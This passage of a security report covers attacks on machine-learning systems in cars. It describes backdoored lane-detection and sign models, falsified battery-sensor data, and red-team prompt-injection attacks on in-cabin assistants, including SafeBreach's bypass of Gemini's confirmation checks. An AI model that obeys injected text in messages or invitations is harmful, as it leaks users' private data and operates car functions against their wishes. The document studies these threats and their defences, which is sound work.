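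Clean test data also matters. If a carmaker splits one contractor's images into a training set and a test set, both may contain the same wrong labels, and the test would then count the backdoored model's mistakes as correct.

### Lane detection

An attacker may need to poison far less than 10% of the data. Han and colleagues used two traffic cones as their trigger, one upright and one lying down, at a set position near a lane line. The cones look ordinary to a passer-by, but the researchers found no such arrangement in common driving datasets. They added the cones to between 20 and 100 of the 3,626 training images (0.6% to 2.8%) in TuSimple, a public collection of highway scenes, and redrew a lane line in the labels so that it led into the next lane.

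Han and colleagues trained four types of lane model on this data and measured the angle in the image between the true and predicted directions of travel. On 50 images with the cones, unpoisoned models were off by 0.8 to 3.1 degrees, so the cones did little by themselves. Backdoored models were off by 15.8 to 26.3 degrees, and poisoning 20 images worked nearly as well as poisoning 100. On ordinary images, the backdoored models did about as well as the unpoisoned ones. Han and colleagues also report a success rate of about 96%, but the angles are more informative because they show the size of the errors.

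A reviewer might notice a label that contradicts the picture. A second version of the attack gets round this by exploiting the step in which software shrinks each image to the size the model expects. Shrinking gives some pixels much more weight than others, so the attacker changes mainly the pixels that survive. The attacker looks for an image s* that makes

‖s* − s‖ + ‖shrink(s*) − t‖

as small as possible, where s is an innocent picture and t is the small picture that the model should learn from. The reviewer sees a right-hand bend with a correct label. After shrinking, the model receives a left-hand bend with two cones, still labelled as a right-hand bend. This version produced average errors of 21 to 35 degrees. The attacker has to know how the developer shrinks images, but 20 of the 21 open-source lane models that the researchers checked used one of two methods.

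The researchers also tested the backdoors on two unmanned vehicles, in a car park and on a road. One, a small ground vehicle, detected a right-hand bend as a left-hand one, turned left and hit the trees beside the road. This is level III evidence that a backdoor can work through a real camera in real light and change where a vehicle goes. The evidence comes from individual runs, so it does not show how often the attack would succeed.

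*Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2024) used a simpler vehicle, a small open-source robot driving at 1 km/h. A short program kept the robot between the detected lines, and the researchers counted an attack as successful if the robot left its lane. Nothing else on the robot could override the lane model, so the results are hard to apply to a car with a map or a second software stack.

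Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, used harder data. Their team included engineers from the Chinese carmaker Changan. An image generator painted a patch of mud or a cone into 10% of the training images, at the spot on the road where the model was most sensitive. Their attacker needs the original training data and knowledge of the model, which a labelling contractor may not have. The results for mud were:

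| Lane model | Accuracy before and after poisoning, city streets | Attack success, city streets | Attack success, highways |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaneATT | 75.0%, 74.2% | 76.4% | 90.8% |
| ADNet | 85.5%, 82.4% | 66.5% | 80.7% |
| SCNN | 69.8%, 68.8% | 70.7% | 93.5% |
| RESA | 79.0%, 77.4% | 73.4% | 95.4% |

On city images, the backdoor that shifts every lane sideways worked about as reliably as the model's normal lane detection, so the modest success figures make the attack seem weaker than it is. Success is the share of lane points that land close to where the attacker wants them. LaneATT put 74.2% of points in the right place on ordinary city images and 74.2% in the attacker's chosen place when the mud was present.

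The success rate fell to 57% on 100 photographs of real cones, taken on closed roads by day and night. Liao and colleagues expected a drop because the model had never trained on pictures from those roads. Simulated rain, blur or obstruction lowered the rate further, to between 45% and 49%. The experiment used photographs rather than a moving vehicle, so it doesn't show how a car would have responded.

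Liao and colleagues also cite several studies of backdoors in lidar models. An attacker would need a trigger that changes the lidar echoes, such as an object with an unusual shape.

### Models that learn to drive

Some driving models learn by reinforcement, where training rewards them for good actions. *SleeperNets* (2024) reports backdoors in models trained this way after poisoning as little as 0.001% of training steps in the video game Breakout. The attack stops poisoning whenever the backdoor already works every time, so the attacker has to monitor training as it happens. In a simulated highway merge, the share of steps it poisoned was not clearly lower than for rival attacks, so the Breakout figure may not hold for driving.

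The trigger can also be the movements of one or more other cars, as in *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025). Chen, Feng and colleagues described each movement in temporal logic, a formal language for the order and timing of events. They also trained the model to behave normally around similar movements, so that ordinary traffic would be less likely to set off the backdoor. They tested five driving models with six combinations of trigger and response. A filter that looks for odd patterns in camera images would not detect this kind of trigger, but somebody would have to drive the other cars at the right moment.

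### VillainNet

Oygenblik and colleagues attacked a SuperNet, a large network that contains up to 10¹⁹ subnetworks with shared parameters. In their example, a car switches to a slower but more accurate subnetwork when it drives slowly in a storm, and to a quicker one when it drives faster in sunshine. Ordinary poisoning spreads through the shared parameters to virtually all the subnetworks, so a tester who can detect backdoors needs to examine only one.

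VillainNet confines the backdoor to a chosen subnetwork and its close relatives. In each training step, the attacker shows triggered images to the target subnetwork and to random others, and adjusts the parameters to reduce

distance × (random subnetwork's error against the correct label) + weight × (target's error against the attacker's label)

The distance is small for a subnetwork that resembles the target and large for one that doesn't. Training therefore pushes distant subnetworks hard towards the correct answer and barely pushes close ones. The researchers tried three measures of distance, based on computing effort, layout and shared parameters.

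Georgia Tech, where most of the team works, announced a success rate of 99% once the backdoor is active. That is near the top of the range reported in the paper, where twelve attacks on sign recognition succeeded between 75.0% and 99.6% of the time in the target subnetwork, averaging 94%. Accuracy on ordinary signs stayed between 94% and 96%. In the other subnetworks the researchers used as benchmarks, the trigger worked less than 7% of the time, with one exception at 17%.

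The announcement also states that checking takes 66 times the usual effort. To get this figure, the researchers sampled 1,000 subnetworks from each poisoned network and counted those in which the trigger worked suspiciously often. If a share p of subnetworks reveals the attack, a tester needs 1/p samples on average to find one. Across twelve variants of the attack, that number ranged from 15 to 250 and averaged 66. A few high values raise the average, and half of the variants needed fewer than 30 samples.

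The figure of 66 samples is only an average. When p is 1/66, a tester needs about 200 samples for a 95% chance of finding an affected subnetwork. The count also relied on the researchers' own trigger, which a real tester wouldn't know. A carmaker may need fewer than 66, though, because it knows which subnetworks its cars use. If there are only ten, it can examine just those.

The VillainNet experiments tested whether networks mislabelled small pictures of traffic signs and everyday objects when a coloured square was added digitally. Press reports have described the attack as a way to take control of a self-driving car, but the experiments involved no vehicle, planner or brakes, and Oygenblik and colleagues write that they didn't test it on production systems. The sign results are therefore at level II. An attacker could choose a wrong label for a sign, but only while the trigger was in view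 and the car was using an affected subnetwork. The car's response would depend on its tracker, map and planner.

The attack also changes the training procedure, so a labelling contractor could hardly carry it out alone. The attacker has to know the network's structure and the rules the car uses to pick subnetworks. Oygenblik and colleagues list the effort of learning both as a limitation.

### Backdoors in vision-language models

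A vision-language driving model takes in pictures and text, so a trigger can be in either. *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving* (2025) studies reflections as triggers. Reflections attract little attention because they are common on roads. *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026) combines graffiti with triggers that work across languages.

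These backdoors differ from the misleading signs that Burbano and colleagues tested, which worked because the model read the sentence on the sign and followed it. Graffiti can trigger a backdoor even if it has no meaning, so training a model to ignore written instructions wouldn't necessarily remove the backdoor.

The attacker may also want to delay an answer rather than make it wrong. *Energy-Latency Attacks* describes backdoors that keep a model accurate but make it use far more computation when the trigger appears. A language model produces its output word by word, so longer answers take more time. If a driving model writes 50 words a second, a 10-word answer takes 0.2 seconds and a 200-word answer takes 4 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 56 metres. A car that uses its language model only for hints, as Waymo says it does, could carry on without the answer.

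*Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* calls deliberate backdoors in vision-language driving models largely unexplored. The evidence that such backdoors are a threat is therefore weaker than it is for lane detection, where several teams have measured attack success and one has crashed a test vehicle.

### Defences and their limits

**Provenance checks** record where each image, label and model came from and who has changed it, usually with cryptographic signatures. If a contractor turns out to be dishonest, the carmaker can remove that contractor's work and retrain. The record can't show that a genuine contractor drew a lane line in the wrong place. A second contractor could relabel a random sample to look for such errors, but could easily miss a small number of poisoned images. A sample of 100 from TuSimple's 3,626 images has a 94% chance of including at least one poisoned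 image if 100 are poisoned, and about a 43% chance if 20 are.

Relabelling also fails against the image-shrinking attack, because the labels match what the reviewer sees. To catch the attack, reviewers would have to look at the shrunken images, which developers normally generate automatically during training. Software is no better at detecting well-made triggers. When Liao and colleagues asked a vision-language model to look for anomalies in 100 poisoned images, it flagged 6% of those with cones and 3% of those with mud.

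**Backdoor scanning** examines the finished model. Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest change that makes a model assign almost any image to a given class. If one class needs a much smaller change than the others, the model probably has a backdoor. STRIP blends a suspicious image with several clean ones and checks whether the answer stays the same, because a strong trigger tends to determine the answer whatever else is in the picture. Han and colleagues explain that neither method suits lane models, which output the positions of lines rather than a class.

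A carmaker can also try to remove a backdoor without finding it. Liao and colleagues retrained a poisoned lane model on clean data for 50 rounds, and the attack's success rate fell only from 74% to 64%. They then removed 400 of the 512 units in the network's last convolutional layer. This cut the success rate to 16%, but accuracy on ordinary images fell from 74% to 21%, which made the model useless.

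**Robust aggregation** protects federated learning by limiting the influence of any one car. If 99 cars send updates that raise a parameter by 0.01 and one hacked car sends an update that lowers it by 5, the average update lowers it by 0.04, while the median still raises it by 0.01. The median fails once hacked cars are in the majority, and a smaller group can shift it gradually with values that look normal. Stricter filters may throw out honest updates from cars that drive on unusual roads, which are often the most useful. Updates can also reveal personal information, but encryption that hides each car's update from the server makes outliers harder to find.

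### From one model to a whole fleet

If a carmaker sends out a poisoned model in an update, every car that receives it has the flaw until engineers find it and send out a replacement. An altered sign affects only the cars that pass it, and somebody can take it down. The spread ratings by Dede and colleagues reflect this difference, ranging from low for altered signs to high for a tampered model.

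Even if every car has the backdoor, a car misbehaves only when it encounters the trigger. If the trigger is rare, the attacker has to set it up wherever the attack should happen. A more common trigger does damage without further effort but is easier to discover. Suppose a trigger occurs by chance once in 10 million kilometres. A test programme of 100,000 kilometres has about a 1% chance of encountering it, while a million cars that each drive 30 kilometres a day will together encounter it about three times a day.

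Access is the main obstacle. Anyone can walk up to a road sign, but few people can alter a carmaker's training data, and they usually have to wait until the finished model is on the road to check whether their changes survived. The attack-potential points used earlier show the difference, though the ratings are again illustrative. An expert at a labelling firm who needs six months, restricted information and a moderate window of opportunity scores 30, or very low feasibility. A proficient follower with a published method and a month scores 14, or medium feasibility. The follower who copied the altered sign scored only 5, because that attack needs no inside access.

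Poisoning and backdoors therefore matter for both driver assistance and automated driving, although Wooderson and colleagues left them out for driver assistance. The best experiments concern lane detection, which directly controls the steering in many cars with driver assistance. Robotaxi fleets are smaller, but they have no driver to correct the steering. For both systems, a carmaker's suppliers and staff pose a greater risk than strangers at the roadside.

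## Experiments on battery estimation

A battery's sensors are inside a closed pack, so the people who can reach them or their data are mainly owners, workshops, charging companies and anyone who breaks into the carmaker's servers. Some of them could profit from a wrong estimate. For example, an owner might want the battery to look worn out before the warranty ends, or a seller might want it to look healthy.

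### How the estimates work

Estimating a battery's charge by adding up the measured current accumulates the sensor's errors. Suppose the sensor on a 75 Ah battery reads 1 A too low while the car is driving. After 10 hours of driving, the count has missed 10 Ah, or about 13% of the battery's capacity. If the display shows 20%, the battery has less than 7% left. The error is the same whether the sensor is faulty or somebody has altered its signal.

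The electrical model that corrects the count predicts, in its simplest form, the voltage that the sensor should read:

predicted voltage = resting voltage at the estimated charge − current × resistance

The resting voltage rises with charge. A filter, usually a Kalman filter, then adjusts the estimate:

new estimate = counted charge + gain × (measured voltage − predicted voltage)

In the example, the count is too high, so the model predicts a higher voltage than the sensor measures and the filter lowers the estimate. To cause a lasting error, an attacker therefore has to falsify the voltage as well as the current.

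Estimating a battery's state of health requires measuring its capacity. Suppose charging a battery from 30% to 80% takes 30 Ah, with both percentages determined from its resting voltage. Its full capacity is then 30 / 0.5 = 60 Ah, and if it held 75 Ah when new, its state of health is 80%. An attacker who inflates every current reading by 5% raises the estimate to 84%.

Learned models estimate battery health from patterns in the charging data. *SOH-KLSTM* (2025) lists several kinds, including random forests, convolutional networks and LSTMs, which are networks for sequences. In *A novel Neural-ODE model for the state of health estimation*, Li, He and Liu (2025) give their network the times at which a cell reaches certain voltages during constant-current charging. They trained it on cells tested by NASA and Oxford, and its errors on two other datasets were as low as 1.01% and 2.24%.

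The charge estimate is normally computed in the car, while the health estimate can be computed in the cloud. *Secure Estimation of Battery Voltage Under Sensor Attacks* (Ghosh and Roy, 2025) describes a design in which the car sends its voltage readings to a battery management system in the cloud, which sends back the charging current to use. An attacker on that connection could influence the battery as well as the number on the display. It is unclear how many cars on sale work this way.

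### False sensor readings

False sensor readings can mislead any estimator, whether or not it uses machine learning. In *A Study of EV BMS Cyber Security* (2018), Rahman, Aburub and colleagues tested this on a small neural network that predicted the charge of 12-volt lead-acid batteries. They knew of no earlier work on the security of charge prediction. They trained the network on data from an old battery, and it predicted the charge of a new one with an average error of 4% over 60 cycles. When they replaced the new battery's inputs and charge values with those of a third battery, the error rose to 16%. Replacing only the charge values raised it to 6%.

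Rahman and colleagues concluded that the network had detected the tampering. But only someone who knows the true charge, which a driver doesn't, can see that the error has grown. Their charge values also match the charge delivered in one full discharge divided by the rated capacity, which is closer to state of health than to state of charge. The study is now mainly of historical interest, since replacing whole records is crude and would cause errors in a formula too.

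Later researchers worked out how an attacker could hide the change. Padisala, Vyas and Dey (2024), in *Exploring Adversarial Threat Models in Cyber Physical Battery Systems*, let the attacker alter both the current that a lithium-ion cell receives and the voltage reading that the software gets back. The attacker chooses an extra current that minimises a weighted sum of three things:

miss at the end + deviation from the attacker's planned path + size of the extra current

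The last term keeps the current too low to trip a current limit. The attacker then uses a model of the cell to calculate how the extra current will change the voltage, and removes that change from the reading.

Padisala and colleagues tested the attack on a real 4 Ah cell, with current profiles based on standard driving cycles. The user wanted to discharge the cell from 80% to 50%, but the attack took it down to 20%. In the charging tests, a cell that should have stopped at 50% charged to 80%. In one discharge test, the falsified voltage typically differed from the normal voltage by about 0.04 volts, on a cell that operates between 2.5 and 4.2 volts. In a charging test, the attack changed the temperature by less than 1 °C. The attack also worked on a cell from another manufacturer.

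These charge levels are all within the range of everyday use, so the experiment doesn't show that the attack can make a cell dangerous. It also treats voltage as the only electrical measurement. A car also measures current, so the attacker would have to falsify that reading too, or the count of charge calculated from it would reveal the extra discharge.

Trevizan, O'Brien and Rao, in *Detecting Stealthy False Data Injection Attacks in State of Charge Estimation*, simulated an attacker who can alter every reading. They connected three simulated cells in series, with a Kalman filter to estimate the charge and an alarm for unusual gaps between the measured and predicted voltages. The attacker shifted the current reading by 1 A and changed the voltage readings by

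voltage predicted from the false data − voltage predicted from the true data

The attack leaves the gap that the alarm monitors unchanged while the charge estimate drifts from the true value. The alarm flagged 0.0014% of data points, less than the 0.01% its designers expected from noise alone.

The attack requires a great deal of access. The attacker needs the battery model, all the data streams and two estimators running at once, one on the true data and one on the false. Trevizan and colleagues found a lightweight defence, in which the sensor adds a secret, constantly changing number to each reading and the estimator subtracts it. An attacker who doesn't know these numbers can't work out the right voltage change, and in the simulation the alarm then flagged 2.48% of data points. The method is weaker than cryptographic authentication, and an alarm doesn't show whether the cause is an attack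 or a broken sensor.

Two related studies describe more sophisticated attacks. In *Invisible Manipulation Deep Reinforcement Learning Enhanced Stealthy Attacks* (2024), the attacker steers a grid battery's charge estimate towards a chosen error at a chosen time. Longer attacks usually produced larger errors. *Dual State-space Fidelity Blade (D-STAB)* (2025) covers a charging task in which the defender uses a simplified battery model. An attacker with a more detailed model can push the battery into states that the defender can't detect with the simpler one.

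Ghosh and Roy simulated a more dangerous attack, which froze the voltage reading of a cell that was 36% full and charging at 5 A. A charger commonly supplies a constant current until the cell reaches its voltage limit, then holds the voltage and lets the current fall. Because the cloud system kept using the frozen reading, it couldn't detect when the cell reached the limit, and the cell could overcharge. Ghosh and Roy's defence replaces the suspect readings with predictions based on earlier ones. It produced accurate voltages in the simulation, but it starts only after a separate detector has identified the attack.

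### Changes shaped to a learned model

Adversarial examples for a battery usually need the same access as other false readings, because an attacker can't change a voltage reading with a sticker, as they could a camera image. But in an adversarial example, the attacker looks for small changes that affect the network's output unusually strongly.

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial training defense strategy for lithium-ion batteries state of health estimation*, attacked a convolutional network with projected gradient descent, which takes many small gradient steps within a fixed limit. The attack made the error up to 11.4 times as large and let the attacker control how fast the battery seemed to age. If a model is normally wrong by 1 percentage point, an increase of that size would make it wrong by about 11 points, so a battery at 75% health could appear to be at 64%. A battery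 model can therefore be vulnerable even if it has few inputs. Adversarial training reduced the largest error to 15% of the undefended model's, or less than 2 points in the same example.

The black-box attack by Min et al. exploits the fact that any signal over time has slow and fast components. The slow ones include the overall shape of a charging curve, which carries much of the information about ageing, while the fast ones include much of the sensor noise. The attacker alters the slow components but preserves the relationships between them, so the curve still looks plausible. A filter that smooths out noise would probably leave these changes in place. The abstract describes the attack as effective but gives no error figures, so it is weaker evidence than Zheng et al.'s results.

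The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning Reveals Stealthy Risks in Battery Health Estimation* (2026) describes ReLASA, a program that learns by trial and error how to alter voltage and current together. During training, it receives feedback from the battery-health model and from several detectors, including one that checks whether the readings still obey Ohm's law. The researchers tested it against four types of network, using a public MIT dataset and cells they built themselves. The altered readings caused errors in the health estimates but triggered little response from the detectors. The announcement doesn't give the size of the errors.

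None of these experiments used a complete car, so they fit best at level II on the concreteness scale. They show that learned battery-health models are vulnerable once an attacker controls their inputs, but gaining that control is harder than exploiting it.

### Poisoning, copying and inferring habits

No published experiment seems to have corrupted data from a fleet of cars to mislead a battery model, so Wooderson and colleagues were relying on reasoning when they assigned poisoning to battery management. In *Adversarial defense for battery state-of-health prediction models*, Mohammadi and Sohn (2025) call their attack data poisoning, but they use the fast gradient sign method, a standard way to make adversarial examples. The closest evidence comes from *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning for Autonomous Driving*, in which Garg, Jönsson and colleagues (2024) poisoned a model that predicts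 vehicles' paths. Like a battery estimator, that model outputs numbers.

A group of owners would have more influence if there were fewer similar cars. If 100 owners in a fleet of 10,000 each overstate their battery's health by 20 points, the fleet average rises by only 0.2 points. If their cars all use a cell type found in only 200 cars, the average for that type rises by 10 points. An employee at a test laboratory could have even more influence, because one laboratory may supply all the records for a cell.

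Model extraction also seems untested on batteries. The commercial motive is clear, and anyone who buys the car also gets the controller. But an attacker who only wants to falsify readings may not need a copy of the model. Padisala and colleagues worked out their cell's electrical properties by testing the cell itself, and an attacker could buy the same type of cell and do the same. A copy would be more useful for attacking a learned health model, because the most effective change to its inputs depends on the model's weights.

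Researchers experimenting on driving and charging habits have attacked the data rather than the car's estimator. Marchiori and Conti (2025), in *Leaky Batteries*, used records of battery consumption to identify the driver, recognise the driving style and count the occupants. When they knew the person's habits, they could also infer where a trip began and ended. Their average success rate was 95.4% on simulated and real data.

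Results on identifying individual cars from charging data are mixed. Brighente, Conti and colleagues (2021), in *EVScout2.0*, recognised cars from electrical signals during charging, with precision and recall of up to 0.88. Gangwal, Jain and Conti (2022), in *On the Feasibility of Profiling Electric Vehicles through Charging Data*, then tried an improved method on 25,032 sessions from 530 cars and found it extremely difficult to identify single cars at that scale. Marchiori, Donadel and colleagues (2025) returned to the problem using charging voltage, which they see as both a privacy risk and a possible way to authenticate a car. Owners therefore have reason to worry about who receives their battery data. No experiment seems to have tested whether a trained battery-health model would reveal whose cars were in its training data.

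### From a wrong estimate to harm

| Error | Likely result | Who might want it |
|---|---|---|
| Charge too high | The car runs out earlier than the display suggests | A vandal or extortionist |
| Charge too low | The car charges past its chosen limit and ages sooner | A vandal or extortionist |
| Health too high | A buyer overpays, or a valid warranty claim fails | A seller, or a dishonest manufacturer |
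| Health too low | The manufacturer replaces a good battery | An owner near the end of the warranty |
| Fault hidden | A warning comes late or not at all | A saboteur, or a seller hiding a defect |

If the charge estimate is 13 percentage points too low, an owner who sets the car to stop charging at 80% will charge it to about 93%. *Battery health reporting fails independent validation across manufacturers* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,114 electric cars and found that more time at high charge was associated with worse battery health. In three groups of models, the cars that spent the most time at high charge had 2% to 5% less capacity than those that spent the least. An attack that lowers the estimate would therefore probably take months or years to cause noticeable ageing.

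An attacker can also reduce range by switching on the heating and other equipment. *Vulnerabilities of Electric Vehicle Battery Packs to Cyberattacks* (2017) estimates that this could drain up to 20% of the range within an hour in some cars with batteries below 40 kWh. The driver can restore the range by recharging. At a public charging station, the car itself may send a false charge level. *Regression Based Anomaly Detection in Electric Vehicle State of Charge Fluctuations* (2024) lists energy theft and lost revenue as possible consequences of attacks on charging data. It uses a learned model to flag charge values that don't fit the expected changes.

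Warranty and resale fraud are more plausible motives, because they can bring in money without harming anyone physically. Warranties typically promise a repair or replacement below 70% to 80% health, and the manufacturer's own software calculates that figure. Park and colleagues compared it with the charge that each battery took in between two fixed voltages during slow charging. The table shows the differences between the most and least heavily used quarters of each group:

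| Group of models | Difference in measured capacity | Difference in reported health |
|---|---|---|
| Hyundai Porter and Kia Bongo | 24.7% | 0.4 points |
| Kia Niro and Hyundai Kona | 20.7% | 1.6 points |
| Hyundai group platform, 192 cells in series | 16.4% | 1.0 points |
| Hyundai group platform, 180 cells in series | 12.2% | 4.9 points |

More than 380 Audis and Volkswagens gave no health figure through the diagnostic port. Three of the six researchers list a company, Betterwhy, as an affiliation, and their capacity measure substitutes for a full laboratory test. But the measure closely tracked the true capacity of a laboratory cell of a type used in the fleet, so the mismatch is hard to dismiss.

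These errors make an attack harder to notice, even though no attack caused them. A buyer can't tell whether a wrong 98% is falsified or an ordinary error. A carmaker that trains a new model on the health figures its cars report would also pass the existing errors on to it. An independent capacity test would expose a seller who has changed only the final number, but not necessarily one who falsifies the voltage and current readings, because Park and colleagues' method uses the same readings. The EU will require more transparency about battery health from 2027, which gives sellers a stronger reason to falsify the figure if buyers come to rely on it.

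### What the protection circuits stop

Padisala and colleagues explain that protection against excessive current typically uses a physical switch or fuse. Software usually checks the measured voltage and temperature against their limits. If an attack corrupts only a learned estimate, the voltage check still works because it doesn't use the estimate. But the check and the estimator can both fail if an attacker falsifies the voltage reading. The attacker might also change the limits in the software.

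A fuse doesn't stop slow overcharging, because the current is far below what fast charging requires. An extra 5 A for five hours adds 25 Ah, a third of the capacity of a 75 Ah battery. Severe overcharging can start thermal runaway, in which a cell heats itself uncontrollably and may catch fire. A separate circuit with its own connection to each cell would prevent this by cutting off the charger at the maximum voltage, whatever data the main software had received. A similar circuit with its own temperature sensors could disconnect an overheating pack, but it couldn't cool cells already in thermal runaway.

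Even fully independent limits don't prevent harm that occurs within them. They can't correct a false figure for driving range or battery health, or stop a car from spending every night at 95% charge. They also react late to a slowly developing fault, because a damaged cell may behave oddly long before it reaches a limit. An attacker may also want to trigger the protection. Trevizan and colleagues point out that false readings could do this and take a battery out of service, which in a car could leave the driver stranded.

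### Falsified data compared with the physical surroundings

An attacker outside the car has few ways to affect the battery's sensors. Heating the pack changes its real temperature, which the estimator is supposed to take into account. Electromagnetic interference is a more serious possibility. *ChargeX* (2023) cites experiments in which attackers used it to manipulate a battery system's feedback signal and damage the vehicle. Such interference would also cause errors in a conventional program, and it would be hard to control precisely enough to produce the small, coordinated changes needed to attack a particular network. A malicious charging station has better control because it supplies the current, which it could in principle vary to distort a learned health estimate. None of the experiments described here tested this.

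Falsified data is the most important threat to battery management. Owners and sellers have a financial motive and can work on their own cars for as long as they like, and false readings can bypass both the estimator and the software limits. But most of these attacks don't exploit the learned model, so signed messages and tamper-resistant sensors would help more than retraining it. Poisoning comes second, mainly because of test laboratories and rare cell types, although there is less evidence for it. It would become more important if carmakers used one shared cloud model to decide warranty claims, because a single corrupted dataset could then affect thousands of owners.

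## Red-team tests of in-cabin assistants

A stranger can reach an in-cabin assistant by sending the driver a text message, but has almost no way to reach a battery estimator. Red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, have attacked assistants already on the market by sending messages to their users. Most of them tested assistants on phones or in office software rather than in cars, so applying their results to a car requires some care.

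### The path of a request

When the driver asks to hear new messages, speech recognition turns the request into text. The assistant's software sends this text to the language model with the carmaker's instructions, the recent conversation and a list of tools (functions the model may request). A search step may add passages from the owner's manual, an inbox or the assistant's memory of earlier trips. The model then answers or makes a tool call, which is a structured request, for example to fetch the messages. Ordinary code carries out the call and returns the result to the model, which may make more calls before it writes a reply for the car to read aloud.

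BMW's CarExpert, which answers questions about the car, follows much of this path. *Automated Factual Benchmarking for In-Car Conversational Systems using Large Language Models* (Giebisch, Friedl and colleagues, 2025) describes how one component searches the manual and another writes an answer from the retrieved passages. One filter checks the input and another checks the output.

If the request concerns a car function, the software also has to settle whether to carry it out. Afroze, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Intent to Action*, treat this as a function of four inputs:

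decision = model(command, speaker, vehicle state, available tools)

The assistant chooses one of seven responses to a command: execute it, refuse, ask for clarification, ask for confirmation, leave it to the manual controls, start an emergency response, or make no tool call because the function is missing. The same command to unlock the doors may be fine in a parked car and dangerous on a motorway.

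### What production assistants may do

Google publishes the clearest account of an assistant's functions. Its Gemini assistant runs either on the car's own computer ("Google built-in") or on a phone connected through Android Auto. *Your car with Google built-in is about to get smarter* (Agnihotri, 2026) describes the built-in version, which began reaching new and existing cars in the United States in April. Google's *Chat with Gemini in your car* and *Gemini is here for Android Auto* (Kim, 2025) describe the functions of the phone version. Kim reports that over 250 million cars support Android Auto.

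*Agent2Agent Threats in Safety-Critical LLM Assistants* (Stappen, Turan and colleagues, 2026) gives the best summary of three assistants: BMW's, which uses Amazon's Alexa model; Volkswagen's, which uses ChatGPT; and Mercedes-Benz's, which uses Gemini. Half of the team works at BMW, so the paper's account of the Volkswagen and Mercedes-Benz assistants is second-hand.

| Assistant | What it may operate | What it may read |
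|---|---|---|
| Gemini, built into the car | Navigation, radio and music, replies to messages, heating, defroster | Text messages, map information, battery status, owner's manual |
| Gemini, through Android Auto | Calls, text messages, navigation, music | Email, reviews of places |
| BMW, Volkswagen and Mercedes-Benz | Climate, windows, lighting, navigation, reservations | Learned driver preferences, outside services |

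In April, Google also announced access to Gmail, Calendar and Google Home for the built-in version. None of these documents lists steering, braking or acceleration among the assistant's functions.

### Direct and indirect injection

An occupant usually gains little from a direct injection, such as one that makes the assistant operate a function it should refuse while the car is moving, because someone in the front seat can press most of the buttons anyway. The occupant gains more if the assistant holds another person's data. Google warns parents that anyone in the vehicle can use Gemini in Android Auto, so a passenger might simply ask about the owner's messages.

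Shared memory is another risk, because an assistant that confuses its users could reveal one driver's habits to another. In *VehicleMemBench* (2026), a benchmark for cars with several users, models used tools well when given the right memories but struggled to store and find those memories themselves. The benchmark measures accuracy and does not test for leaks.

An indirect injection comes from someone outside the conversation and can arrive in a message, web page, calendar entry or podcast description. Restaurant reviews are another possible route, since strangers write them and the assistant may read them out. The roadside signs that redirected driving models work on the same principle, but reach the model through the camera.

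Stappen and colleagues divide such an attack into a poison path, which carries the hostile text to the assistant, and a trigger path, which gets the assistant to read it. Each step has a cost:

cost of a step = placing the text + opening a channel, if needed + getting the assistant to read it

A text message is an easy way to attack an in-cabin assistant, because the attacker needs only a phone number and drivers often ask to hear their messages. Instructions hidden in the assistant's memory are harder to place, but they can affect the assistant again on later trips.

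Assistants may also receive text from other companies' software agents, for example when they book a restaurant table. Google's Agent2Agent protocol verifies which agent sent a message, but it leaves the receiving agent to check the content. If an attacker takes over the restaurant's agent, its messages arrive with valid credentials, and the assistant's model may trust them as much as the driver's words. Stappen and colleagues looked only for possible attack paths. They treated every connection as equally easy to exploit and left tests on production systems for later.

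### One message, several outcomes

In the earlier example, a text message with a hidden instruction enters the model's input when the driver asks for new messages. If the model follows the instruction, the damage depends on which tools the assistant's software runs without further checks.

*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) adapts the carmakers' threat analysis to language-model assistants. It scores likelihood from 0 to 3 as the average of six factors. Five resemble the attack-potential factors used earlier, and the sixth is how much the victim has to do. This message scores 3 for needing a laptop, 2 for proficient skill, 3 for an unlimited window of opportunity, 2 for knowledge of the victim's number, 3 for less than a day's work, and 2 for a routine request by the victim. The average is 2.5, which counts as very likely.

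The table applies their risk matrix at that likelihood. The choice of cases is illustrative.

| What the software lets the model do | Result | Impact | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only speak | A false answer | Minor | Medium |
| Change the cabin heating | Discomfort, some lost range | Minor | Medium |
| Read the calendar and send messages | The attacker receives the day's appointments | Severe | Very high |
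| Read email and send messages | The attacker receives private email | Critical | Critical |
| Control the car's movement | A collision | Critical | Critical |

The model makes the same mistake in every row. A leak requires permission both to read private data and to send something out, so a carmaker can prevent it by withholding either permission while the model is handling a stranger's text. A collision requires a permission that the assistants above don't appear to have. Leaks therefore rank above physical harm for current assistants, whose main selling points include reading private messages and sending new ones.

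### Attacks on general assistants

Nassi and colleagues demonstrated 14 attack scenarios against Gemini on the web, on phones and in Google Assistant. They used their own accounts and planted the attack text in calendar invitations, emails and shared documents. Some attacks leaked emails, streamed video of the user or opened windows in a smart home. They rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high to critical, but they don't report how often each attack worked. Google replied that the techniques were theoretical, but it also announced new confirmations, checks on web links and software that detects injected text.

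*Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026), a later disclosure from Yair's company, SafeBreach, describes an attack that is closer to driving. The hostile text arrived in a notification from an ordinary messaging app, and the victim asked Gemini to read notifications aloud, as a driver might. Gemini could then announce a fake message that seemed to come from one of the victim's real contacts. A driver can't easily check the phone and may well do what a manager or relative seems to be asking.

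Google's new defences blocked every attempt to trigger tools with the older method. SafeBreach got round them by making the written record of the conversation differ from what the user heard. The record contained a request for permission, while the user heard a harmless question and answered yes. The assistant treated that answer as permission and opened windows, changed its long-term memory and set up a daily task that read the user's recent messages. SafeBreach reported the problem in August 2025, and Google confirmed a fix in November. TechRepublic's *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users* reports that the researchers found no sign that criminals had used the attack.

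Calendar entries remained a problem after the first round of fixes. Android Authority's *This Gemini Calendar trick turns a simple invite into a privacy nightmare* (2026) describes an invitation that made Gemini summarise the user's private meetings and write the summary into a new event.

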